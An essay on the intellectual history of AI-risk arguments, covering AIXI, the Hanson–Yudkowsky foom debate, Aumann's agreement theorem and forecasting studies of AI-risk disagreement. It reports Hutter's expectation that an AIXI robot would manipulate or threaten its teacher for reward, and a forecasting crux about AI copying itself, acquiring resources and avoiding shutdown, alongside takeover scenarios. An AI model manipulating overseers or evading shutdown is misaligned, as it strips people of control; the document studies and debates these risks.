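Yudkowsky gave his practical reason in a 2011 interview with John Baez, a mathematical physicist at the University of California, Riverside. He said that he had spent years failing to interest people in his AI work before he explained the basics. He complained that AI research could not compete with a charity for kittens with rare diseases unless the audience understood scope insensitivity and marginal benefit. He said, without giving figures, that the Singularity Institute had grown faster and attracted "more interesting people" since he had started explaining these things.

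He also told Baez that Friendly AI was unusually easy to get wrong, because people discussing it can make mistakes about artificial intelligence, morality, the nature of morality, very powerful beings and ideal societies all at once. He had written the essays partly to "immunize people against all the usual mistakes".

This kind of immunity requires somebody to decide in advance which ideas are mistakes. A reader who has learned to recognise many bad objections to the argument about AI may be quicker to dismiss a good objection that resembles one of them. Baez had a related worry about both environmentalists and people interested in the Singularity. He worried that each group does its serious thinking among people who already agree, becomes more confident than an outsider would consider reasonable, and easily sees the cognitive defects of every group except its own.

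### An ideal reasoner in one line

Baez asked whether rationality had a simple core or was just a long list of tips. Yudkowsky answered that large parts of it were simple for a reasoner with unlimited computing power. Such a reasoner would get its starting probabilities from Solomonoff induction, update them with Bayes' theorem, and choose the action with the highest expected utility.

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised his method in the 1960s. In Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky, a character explains it as Bayesian updating on a mixture of all computable probability distributions. The method represents each hypothesis as a computer program that generates the data. A program *n* bits long gets a starting weight of 2^(−*n*), the chance of producing it by flipping a coin for every bit, so each additional bit halves the weight. This is a precise form of Occam's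 razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the facts equally well.

Suppose one hypothesis takes ten more bits to write than another, so it starts out 1,024 times less probable. If every new observation is twice as likely under the longer hypothesis, the odds double in its favour each time. The two are equally probable after ten observations, and after twenty the longer one is 1,024 times more probable. A complicated hypothesis can therefore overtake a simpler one, but only with enough evidence to offset its lower starting probability.

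Solomonoff induction learns quickly when a computable process generates the data. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a proof that if a forecaster who knew the true probabilities from the start would make *E* errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most *E* plus some multiple of √*E*. If *E* is 10,000, the number of extra errors is at most some multiple of 100.

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, turned this method of prediction into a method of action in 2000 and named the resulting agent AIXI. It receives observations and numerical rewards from its surroundings and tries to collect as much reward as it can. In simplified form, the rule is:

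Choose the plan *p* with the highest V(*p*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) × R(*p*, *q*).

- *p* is a complete plan, which specifies an action for every series of observations the agent might receive.
- *q* is a program that could be generating everything the agent observes, and Σ means adding up over all the programs that fit what it has observed so far.
- ℓ(*q*) is the length of that program in bits, so 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) is its weight.
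- R(*p*, *q*) is the total future reward the agent would collect, up to the end of a fixed lifetime, if it followed the plan and that program were the true one.
- V(*p*) is the plan's overall score.

If only two programs still fit, one of 10 bits and one of 12, the shorter has four times the weight. Plan A earns 1 point if the shorter program is true, plan B earns 10 points if the longer one is true, and each earns nothing otherwise. In relative terms, A scores 4 × 1 = 4 and B scores 1 × 10 = 10, so AIXI chooses B, even though B will probably earn nothing.

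Bayes' theorem determines which programs remain in the sum, although it seems to be missing from the rule. Each program predicts one definite series of observations, so it gives whatever happens a probability of one or zero. Updating therefore means crossing out every program that made a wrong prediction. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) writes the rule as a long alternation of maximising and averaging, because the agent chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. He argued that AIXI was a mathematical "solution" to the problem of AI, although he had proved only that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. That is a weak kind of optimality, and Hutter acknowledged that he wanted stronger results.

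AIXI provides the best argument for treating rationality and AI as one subject, because its formula describes perfect reasoning and is also a design for a machine. The formula doesn't specify the reward, and the mathematics puts no limit on what the reward can be, so studying ideal reasoning also raises the question of AI risk. Hutter imagined releasing a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain into society and listed questions to investigate before doing so. He expected the robot to manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. He left open whether such machines would be friendly or would be "egoists, psychopaths, and/or killers".

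### Why no computer can run AIXI

The rule requires the agent to find every program that fits its observations, and the only general way to do that is to run them all. Some programs run forever without producing another digit, and waiting longer cannot always show whether a program is stuck or about to print the right answer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop, so faster hardware would not help. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) gives Turing's result as the reason nobody can compute AIXI.

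A function is limit-computable if some program can keep improving its answer and eventually settle on the right one, even though nobody can tell when it has settled. Hutter described AIXI as limit-computable in 2012, but Leike and Hutter later proved that AIXI with an infinite future is not limit-computable under Hutter's original definition of value.

Leike and Hutter traced the difficulty to two sources. When two actions have exactly equal value, either will do, but confirming that they are equal can take forever. The original definition of value also counted only the futures in which the agent's world goes on forever. They made the theory limit-computable by redefining value and accepting any action within a tiny margin of the best one. They cared about this because they thought an ideal that no ordinary computer could even approach would be useless for guiding research.

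Cruder approximations do run on real computers. In 2011, a program that combined a compression method with random sampling of possible futures learned to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules.

### From a salesman's argument to a dangerous machine

Few readers of the Sequences worked through Hutter's mathematics. They didn't need to, because Yudkowsky also led them towards AI through a series of lessons that begins with ordinary human error.

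When Baez asked for the most important idea in rationality, Yudkowsky described two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. An honest investigator studies the signs on the boxes, adds up the evidence and writes at the bottom of the page that box A has a 37 per cent chance of holding the diamond. The owner of box A hires a salesman, who first writes at the bottom of a page that box A holds the diamond and then fills the space above with arguments. He would have written the same conclusion wherever the diamond was, so it is no evidence of the diamond's location. Yudkowsky called this rationalization and thought people constantly do it to themselves.

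Readers can use this to test their hopes about AI. Someone who expects a superintelligent machine to be kind should ask whether they would still expect it if they had no wish for it to be true. The same test applies to someone who runs an institute for preventing dangerous AI and would find it awkward to learn that AI is safe.

Another lesson is not to project one's own mind onto others. Yudkowsky told Baez that people ask what AIs will do as if AIs were a single foreign tribe. He preferred to picture an enormous space of possible minds in which all of humanity occupies a tiny dot. People also imagine that a machine will look over its goals and notice that they are silly. He answered that the AI is the code, with no separate spirit inside to review it. This removes a reason for optimism, but it isn't enough to predict how AIs will behave, because if minds can be almost anything, some of them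 will be pleasant.

He used evolution as a real example of powerful design without human purposes. His 2007 essay described an experiment by the biologist Michael Wade. Some biologists had supposed that natural selection could favour groups whose members bred less when food was short. In the 1970s Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory and selected the groups with the smallest populations. The beetles ate more of one another's eggs and larvae rather than holding back from breeding. This kept the populations small, but a humane person would not have thought of that solution.

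Yudkowsky also used natural selection to argue that a thing's goals can differ from the pressure that shaped it. Selection favours whatever leaves the most copies of a gene, but it produced people who love music, laugh at jokes and use contraception.

To show that almost-right goals aren't good enough, Yudkowsky asked Baez to imagine aliens who share every human value except our dislike of boredom. They might search for the single best experience and then repeat it until the stars went out, which they would consider a triumph and we would find close to worthless. Yudkowsky concluded that a powerful AI with slightly wrong values could destroy nearly everything people care about, and that its makers would have to get the values right before it became powerful. He rejected Asimov's laws of robotics, literal obedience and the maximisation of happiness. He suggested instead that an AI should do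 what people would decide they wanted if they knew as much as it did, had as long to think and never lost their self-control.

He remarked in the same interview that a single error can send a chain of reasoning to "Outer Mongolia", and this chain is equally vulnerable. The lesson about the salesman is sound regardless of one's views on AI. The lessons about minds and evolution show that an indifferent superintelligence is possible. Most of the alarm comes from the aliens, which are frightening only because they pursue their goal across the universe without limit. A household robot with no concept of boredom would be dull but harmless. To share Yudkowsky's conclusion, a reader has to believe that somebody will build a machine powerful and single-minded enough to remake the world.

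### Scope, marginal impact and Baez's doubts

Even a reader who accepts all this may have other worries, as Baez did. He had worked on quantum gravity but wanted to do something more practical, and the mass extinction of species alarmed him. He asked whether AI might come too late to affect the ecological crisis, in which case perhaps he should work on more urgent problems.

Yudkowsky replied with the kind of calculation he had been teaching. He cited the study of birds and oil ponds, and urged Baez to work out the scale of a problem deliberately. He thought a future in which 95 per cent of other species survive the century was better than one in which 80 per cent do, but that this difference was small compared with the difference between a universe full of happy, curious beings and one in which intelligent life had died out or lost its values.

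To decide where one more person should work, he multiplied the scale of the problem by marginal impact, the difference that person would make. A great many people already worked on the environment, while almost nobody worked on Friendly AI. He said that if there were ten environmentalists and millions of Friendly AI researchers, he could imagine giving the next dollar to the environmentalists. The last factor was the person's own abilities. He didn't know exactly what Baez should do with his life, but he was willing to say "not environmentalism".

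This argument leads from a laboratory finding about birds to a career in existential risk without relying on Solomonoff or Hutter, but it does depend on the probabilities. Yudkowsky told Baez that even a large chance of saving species could hardly compete with a tiny chance of saving the whole future. Readers had already explored the consequences of such reasoning in the comments on *Something to Protect*. One said Yudkowsky had converted him to this arithmetic, and that he would now give up four certain lives for a 0.00000009 per cent chance of saving five billion, since that saves 4.5 on average. Another wrote that the Dark Lords of the Matrix had been in touch and wanted $100 sent to the Singularity Institute.

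The joke's criticism is fair, because anyone can win such an argument by naming a large enough stake. But Yudkowsky probably didn't need the tiny probabilities, since he considered powerful AI likely within a lifetime. He told Baez that he had no idea when it would arrive but would be shocked if it took another century. He thought a median date inferred from how he divided his efforts would be around 2030.

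Yudkowsky also claimed that the date hardly affected his decision, because someone had to solve the problem eventually. This part of his reply is weaker. If AI were two centuries away, an hour spent on the problem in 2011 would achieve much less, because later researchers could do the work with better knowledge of the machines. Civilisation might also collapse first, as Baez feared. The date therefore affects marginal impact, one of the quantities Yudkowsky wanted people to multiply. His remark that practically no one was working on the problem is also out of date, because AI companies and governments now employ people to do so. Baez called the case "ably argued" but did not say that it had changed his plans.

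### How well the theory fits people and machines

Yudkowsky never claimed that people could reason like AIXI. He told Baez that humans make complicated errors that need fixing one at a time, and that asking how to be rational was only ten to a hundred times simpler than asking how the brain works. *Rationality*, LessWrong's set of summaries of the essays, also warns that probability theory and decision theory don't cover the difficulty of being rational as a human. For people, then, the theory is a target, and most of the training has to come from psychology and practice.

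People also seem able to wonder whether Bayesian updating is the wrong method for some situation, which an ideal reasoner that did nothing but Bayesian updating could not do. *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, a LessWrong post, raises the question of why humans are so unlike utility maximisers when they do philosophy.

The theory also has problems as an account of machines. AIXI sits outside the world it studies, like a player outside a video game. In *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue on the LessWrong wiki, one speaker argues that the agent can't even consider the hypothesis that its memory is a physical object, so it might drop an anvil on itself out of curiosity. Another speaker proposes reducing its reward whenever it begins to lift the anvil. That could prevent the accident, but the agent would learn only that anvils are unrewarding and still wouldn't understand that it could be destroyed.

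A specialist in AIXI was less impressed by the problem, commenting that humans don't fully understand their own workings either, and that any learner might fail to know that something is deadly before trying it. Baez made a similar comparison with children who stick pins into electrical sockets, and noted that people inherit some useful caution from their ancestors. Work to fix the problem continues, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends Hutter's framework to agents that are part of the world they predict.

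Yudkowsky's plan for safe AI had a related problem. He hoped that a well-designed AI would prove, before each change to its code, that the change left its goals intact. But he admitted to Baez that existing mathematics couldn't handle an agent that rewrote the part of itself that did the rewriting. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system of proof strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that insisted on such a guarantee might refuse to trust even an exact copy of itself. Yudkowsky was still working on this when Baez spoke to him, so his single theory of reasoning lacked a part that his plan for safe AI depended on.

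The systems companies have since built widen the gap. In the *Resources for Chapter 2* that accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, describe modern AIs as "grown", in contrast to traditional handcrafted software. Engineers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers and use an automatic procedure called gradient descent to nudge the numbers towards better results on enormous amounts of data. Nobody gives the network a prior over all possible programs or writes down what it should value.

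A sceptic can therefore argue that a theory of ideal agents is little help in understanding these machines, which may not have a single set of goals. The lesson about the bored aliens also looks less worrying. Yudkowsky feared that human values were too complicated for anyone to write down, but a model trained on human writing has learned a great deal about them without being given a list. It can explain, for example, why most people would not want to repeat one pleasant experience forever.

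Defenders of the theory can reply that a mind can understand a value without being moved by it, as Yudkowsky had concluded about human morality by 2008. They can add that growing a mind by gradient descent makes the problem worse. Engineers who wrote goals by hand would at least know what they had asked for, but gradient descent selects for good behaviour in training and keeps whatever internal machinery happens to produce it. Natural selection similarly favoured gene-copying but produced people who use contraception. One reader of an early draft said the book showed him how a blind process of growth leads to "weird internal drives we could not have anticipated".

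This is a serious reply, but it rests almost entirely on the lesson about evolution and doesn't use Solomonoff's prior or Hutter's formula. The comparison with evolution is also imperfect, because nobody supervised natural selection, whereas engineers can test a model, find a fault and retrain it. How much that helps depends on whether tests can reveal what a model would do in untested situations.

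The ideal theory can still be useful if machines come closer to it as they become more competent. A system that carries out long and difficult tasks has to keep track of facts and choose actions that work, so it should come to resemble an expected-utility maximiser in those respects, however it works internally. Engineers similarly use the theoretical limit on a heat engine's efficiency, although no real engine reaches it. But they can calculate that limit, whereas nobody can calculate what AIXI would do next. Training also seems more likely to produce competence than to produce one fixed goal that the machine pursues without limit, and the argument about the aliens depends on both.

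### The 2025 book without the preparation

Yudkowsky and Soares no longer ask for a month of reading. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares announced a concise work of about 60,000 words for a broad audience. They wrote it "to stand on its own" and to contain the whole core argument, according to *Resources for Introduction* on the book's website. Further answers to particular questions are online, and they don't expect anyone to read these from end to end. The opening chapter discusses what intelligence is, according to *Resources for Chapter 1*, so readers get the concepts they need as they go.

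The book's shorter version of the argument may have lost something. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine Asterisk, already knew the debates when she reviewed it. In *More Was Possible*, she found the book more accessible and up to date than the authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", with examples that didn't quite make sense and premises that they hadn't fully explained. Yudkowsky would have predicted roughly this in 2011 for a version of the argument without the groundwork. But some of MIRI's own staff told Soares that the short version helped them hold the whole argument in their heads.

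The change also reflects a different view of why the danger has not been addressed. In 2011 Yudkowsky thought people failed to follow the argument because they reasoned badly about scale, minds and morality. In 2025 Soares quoted Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, who blamed the race to build superintelligence on two simpler causes: too few people know about the danger, and some who do are afraid of looking silly. A public campaign can address both without teaching people to reason better.

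If a short book can persuade people by itself, they don't need the training to accept the conclusion, though it may still help them judge whether the conclusion is true. The old essays also still persuade some people. When a newcomer asked under the announcement why the book had to wait four months, one commenter suggested things to read in the meantime, including *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, the series about his early mistakes. The series had moved the commenter from thinking that the orthogonality thesis "kinda makes sense" to thinking it almost certainly correct.

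## The 2008 debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky

Few people were better placed than Robin Hanson to be persuaded by Yudkowsky's view of AI. Both men wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias while most of the Sequences were appearing there. Hanson accepted Bayes' theorem as the standard for beliefs and had written academic papers on why reasonable people shouldn't be comfortable disagreeing. But when the two debated AI on the blog in late 2008, both kept their views.

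The debate ran from 12 November to the middle of December. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects its 55 posts, three of them by guests. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own capabilities very quickly. In an early post, *Setting the Stage*, Hanson listed what they agreed on. Both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and would have an almost unprecedented impact, and both wanted somebody to work on making it friendly. Their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-built AI would go, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

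If many AIs of similar strength arrive together, competition, trade and law might restrain each of them, as they restrain companies now. But if one AI becomes far more powerful than everything else, the future depends on its goals.

### Hanson's case from tools and growth

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to make better tools and keeps the best ones to itself. It tells investors that this will let it dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that tools often improve one another, but that these bursts of improvement usually run out, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed how fast the world economy grows.

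The laboratory of computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart was the nearest thing to a real UberTool. In 1962 he proposed that a team could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build even better ones. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

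If AI is like this, no single project can produce most of what it needs. According to Hanson, the winner of a technological race wins by more if quality depends on a few crucial choices or if one victory makes the next easier, and by less if competitors can copy one another, follow common standards or buy their inputs from each other. Farming and industry had produced less lopsided victories than the origin of life, whose winner seems to have left no trace of any rival. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had come to leak much more easily, which he found encouraging.

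Hanson expected economic growth to speed up sharply again. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years or so under industry, so each change made growth between 60 and 250 times faster. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson thought the most likely cause was emulation: software copies of scanned human brains that could do skilled work and be copied as cheaply as any program. In this scenario, the whole economy would speed up without any single machine taking it over.

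### Yudkowsky's case from the mechanism

After Hanson reworded a sentence about friendliness, Yudkowsky accepted his list of conditions and added several of his own. The most important was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. A mouse helps people work, but it doesn't improve the brain that designs the next mouse. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term and didn't see why AIs would build on their own successes any faster than human teams with good tools.

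Yudkowsky explained recursive self-improvement by contrasting it with an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. Running the compiler on its own code produces a faster compiler, but running it again achieves nothing, because the faster version uses the same tricks. If an AI improved its ability to discover tricks, however, its next search could find improvements that the previous version would have missed. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a post near the end of the debate, Yudkowsky predicted that this process would take off by the time an AI could write its own textbooks on AI theory, and probably well before. A commenter objected that machines would become able to improve themselves one part at a time, with human programmers still involved for much of the process. That would spread the effect over years, during which other projects could keep up.

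Yudkowsky cited chimpanzees as evidence that a modest change in design can have enormous effects. Their brains are about a third the size of ours and have much the same parts, yet only humans build cities and spacecraft. He developed the point in his 2013 paper on the intelligence explosion, arguing that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so the returns on better brains don't seem to have been falling sharply. He admitted that this summary was "incredibly oversimplified". He added that humans have gained a great deal from farming, science and computers but have never been able to use those gains to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could make such improvements to itself.

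Hanson, by contrast, thought humans had pulled ahead of chimpanzees mainly because they could pass on what they learned, so useful discoveries accumulated across whole populations. If he was right, the rise of humans is another case of many minds sharing small insights. AIs might share knowledge even faster than people do, but that alone wouldn't put one AI ahead of all the others.

They also argued about speed. Yudkowsky thought a foom, if it happened at all, could probably go at a speed people would call fast. A two-gigahertz processor performs about 10¹⁵ operations one after another in a week, 10¹⁷ in two years and 10¹⁹ in a century. He considered the range from a week to a century narrow. He added that his main argument would still hold if a foom took two years rather than a week. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible halfway through a two-year foom, the world would have a year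 to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

In *What Core Argument?*, one of the closing posts, Hanson guessed that an AI would have to double its capability about 60 times to go from unimportant to dominant. He found the mathematics behind this unpersuasive because in real economies dozens of factors speed one another up and usually produce steady exponential growth. Anyone can get an explosion on paper by choosing two factors that help each other and leaving out whatever slows them down. This is a strong objection to the claim that self-improvement must lead to explosive growth. It doesn't show that the feedback will be weak in a machine that can redesign itself, and neither man had a measurement of how strong it would be.

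### Inside and outside views

Both men knew Kahneman's work on forecasting, which distinguishes an inside view, based on the plan and the obstacles in its way, from an outside view, based only on the record of comparable cases. In the 1970s Kahneman was helping to write a school textbook in Israel, and his team took the inside view and guessed that the job would take about two years. Kahneman then sought an outside view by asking a colleague how similar teams had done. About 40 per cent had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years, a range that included the eight years Kahneman's team eventually took.

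Hanson took an outside view of AI. At a meeting in Oxford before the debate, he suggested checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted past growth rates. Yudkowsky recalled being surprised, because it had never occurred to him that the theory ought to produce such numbers. He defended what he called a "weak inside view", in which someone who understands the causes of a process can predict roughly what will happen, though not when or how fast.

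Yudkowsky objected to the outside view on the grounds that a trend can stop when its causes change. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, held for decades while human engineers designed the chips. If machines that think a thousand times faster than those engineers take over the design work, nobody should expect the doublings to continue at the same pace. In 2013 Yudkowsky compared this with the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a pattern in past data may disappear once a new policy changes how people behave.

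The outside view also needs a set of comparable cases. Kahneman's colleague could think of many textbook teams, but Hanson had only the few great changes in the human growth rate. Yudkowsky preferred the origin of life and the origin of human minds, and left out farming and industry. Hanson asked why anyone should accept that choice, but the same question applies to his own. Deciding which past events resemble the arrival of AI requires some idea of how AI will work, which is an inside view. The outside view is still a good protection against trusting a detailed story too much, but with so few cases it can't support much confidence either way.

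### What Aumann's theorem requires

By 2008, readers of Overcoming Bias knew of a mathematical result that made the dispute embarrassing. In 1976 the Israeli-American game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current estimates of a claim's probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. Common knowledge is a demanding condition because each person must know the other's estimate, know that the other knows theirs, know that the other knows that they know, and so on without end.

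In the proof, two people, Ann and Bob, share a prior P, and C is the set of possibilities that their common knowledge leaves open. Ann's information divides C into groups of possibilities that she can't tell apart. Because her estimate of the claim's probability is common knowledge, it must have the same value, *q*, in every group. P(claim | C) is a weighted average of her estimates across the groups, so it also equals *q*. By the same argument, P(claim | C) equals Bob's estimate, *r*, so *q* = *r*. If Ann and Bob had different priors, they could assign the claim different probabilities given C, and the proof would fail.

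The economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that people with a shared prior can reach this agreement just by announcing their estimates in turn. Suppose a machine picks a number from 1 to 9 at random, and Ann and Bob want to know how likely it is to be 3 or 4. Ann learns only whether the number is 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and Bob learns only whether it is 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Each knows how the other's information works. The machine picks 2.

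1. Ann knows that the number is 1, 2 or 3, so she says one in three.
2. Bob knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4. Ann's answer rules out only 7, 8 and 9 for him, so he says one in two.
3. Ann now knows that the number is at most 4. Had her range been 4–6, she would be certain of a 4. Her range is 1–3, so she says one in three again.
4. Bob concludes that it can't be 4, and he too says one in three.

Neither reveals what they were told. Bob changes his estimate because Ann heard his and didn't change hers. Ideal reasoners would likewise treat a colleague's stubbornness as evidence about what the colleague knows.

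People disagree about whether the theorem has much to do with real disputes. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a philosophical paper on groups in which any one member can act alone, describes the assumption of identical priors as problematic and points out that it is hard to make honest estimates common knowledge.

### Why neither man gave way

Hanson thought the theorem had real implications for human disagreement. He and Tyler Cowen, a colleague at George Mason University, had argued that people who persist in disagreeing usually assume, without good reason, that they are more rational than the other person. In a 2006 paper he also challenged the excuse that people simply have different priors. An optimist who learns that her outlook came from a random mixture of genes, which could as easily have made her a pessimist, has little reason to keep trusting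 it.

Yudkowsky discussed the theorem in *The Mechanics of Disagreement*, one of the last posts in the debate. Suppose one person has evidence that a coin landed heads and says 80 per cent (odds of four to one), and a second person then answers 25 per cent (one to three). If the second person gave the first one's evidence its full weight, they must have independent evidence of twelve to one for tails, and the first person should accept 25 per cent. But if they distrusted the first person and counted that evidence as only two to one, their own evidence was only six to one for tails. If the distrust was undeserved, the correct answer is then 40 per cent. So each person needs to know how far the other trusts them, and whether any distrust is deserved.

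Yudkowsky allowed three grounds for continuing to disagree with someone: their arguments are clearly wrong, they have clearly failed to take in one's own arguments, or they clearly trust themselves too much. He warned that creationists use all three against scientists, so the other person's failure should also be obvious to outsiders. Hanson replied in the comments that these grounds were not enough, because if each man knew that the other would hold out only when one of them clearly applied, each would take the other's persistence as a sign that one did, and would back down.

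The debate contains good evidence of the grounds Yudkowsky had in mind. In November he told Hanson that a post on friendliness seemed to show "very little familiarity with my positions at all". In *What I Think, If Not Why* he suggested that Hanson hadn't read all the way through his posts on how a Friendly AI would work. If Yudkowsky believed this, he had no reason to treat Hanson's estimate as a summary of all the evidence.

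Hanson's reasons were closer to the theorem. He wrote that he and Yudkowsky differed in how much they relied on their own analysis, and that he preferred to apply standard methods to unusual subjects. He relied on economists who study growth, and accepted the opinion of most veteran AI researchers that human-level AI was many decades away. Someone who wants to learn from other people's estimates would treat Yudkowsky's as one among thousands. If Hanson had moved towards Yudkowsky's view, he would have moved away from the views of nearly all the specialists.

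They also had a disagreement that the theorem doesn't cover, because it could persist even if they agreed on every probability. Hanson objected that even a well-meant AI, built to carry out what humanity would want on reflection, expressed its makers' own love for a certain outcome, and that many people would see the attempt to put it in charge as "an act of war against them". Yudkowsky compared his plan to splitting a pie into equal shares, and denied that this was equivalent to seizing the pie.

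### The 2011 rematch and Hanson's later view

In June 2011 the two debated in person at a private event held by the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Yudkowsky argued that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. Hanson reported that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand, and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. He thought one could probably infer little about him from this, since contrarians usually win such debates. The total number of people taking a side also fell by 20, so the debate may mainly have made listeners less sure.

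Hanson later said, more clearly than either man had in 2008, that the crux was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into the general architecture of thinking are. If a few big ones remain, a team that finds one might build an AI that finds the next before anyone else can, but this won't happen if thousands of small ones remain.

Hanson and Yudkowsky still disagreed when new evidence appeared. In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying human games and within days surpassed the version that had beaten a world champion. Yudkowsky thought this strongly supported his position, because one fairly simple design had overtaken centuries of accumulated human knowledge. Hanson answered that Go is a narrow task, so the result was weak evidence about how many insights general intelligence needs.

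In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, a 2023 essay in Quillette, Hanson still considered a foom unlikely. He described it as a chain of assumptions: an AI finds a far faster way to improve itself, the method works across a very wide range of tasks, the AI becomes an agent with its own goals, those goals change radically, and its owners notice nothing until it is too late. He opposed a moratorium on AI research.

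Later AI systems partly support both men's views. Several companies build comparable systems and quickly pick up one another's methods, which broadly fits Hanson's view that information leaks. But Hanson had also written a post praising Cyc, a long-running project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and general learning methods have far outperformed that approach, as Yudkowsky expected. Neither development settles what happens once AIs do most of the work of improving AI.

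### A larger test, with better manners

Hanson and Yudkowsky may have been unusually stubborn, but disagreement about AI risk also persisted in a larger test with stricter rules. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran a tournament for 169 specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Participants had four months of discussion and a reward for persuading one another, but neither group changed the other's forecasts much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesian agents. They thought it made more sense if people were looking for evidence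 to confirm what they already believed, on questions whose answers were too far off to prove them wrong any time soon.

Some critics thought the superforecasters hadn't heard the arguments properly. So in April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and others who knew the field well. The sceptics read up on the case for concern and questioned experts. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, where they summarised the other person's view and looked for cruxes, meaning events before 2030 that would change somebody's mind. The median time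 spent on the project was 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned group.

The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
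| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The discussions contributed little even to the small convergence. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started taking AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release.

Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so ignorance of them doesn't explain the gap either. The groups also had similar expectations of AI's capabilities. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88 per cent. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

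The best crux that the groups studied in depth was whether evaluators would find, by 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The median sceptic would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1 per cent, if the answer was yes, but thought that only 1 per cent likely.

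Readers of the 2008 debate would have recognised much of the remaining disagreement. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity would die out only after a long chain of things went wrong. The concerned participants thought that survival itself depended on a long chain of successes, and that the large mammals that disappeared when humans arrived were a better comparison. Each group also discounted the other's judgement. Asked how they would respond if three of five leading AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the danger, seven of the nine sceptics who answered said they wouldn't change their own at all.

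The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, and the sceptics had already kept their low estimates through one tournament, so the study can't show how an undecided reader would respond to the same arguments. People in other fields do sometimes change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported that they hadn't, and most of the rest said it was complicated. Those scholars could often run an experiment together, which isn't possible when the disagreement is about human extinction.

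The nearest substitute is to compare short-run predictions. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 of the 172 questions from its 2022 tournament. Both the superforecasters and the specialists had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more badly. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between a person's accuracy and their view of existential risk.

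### Starting points

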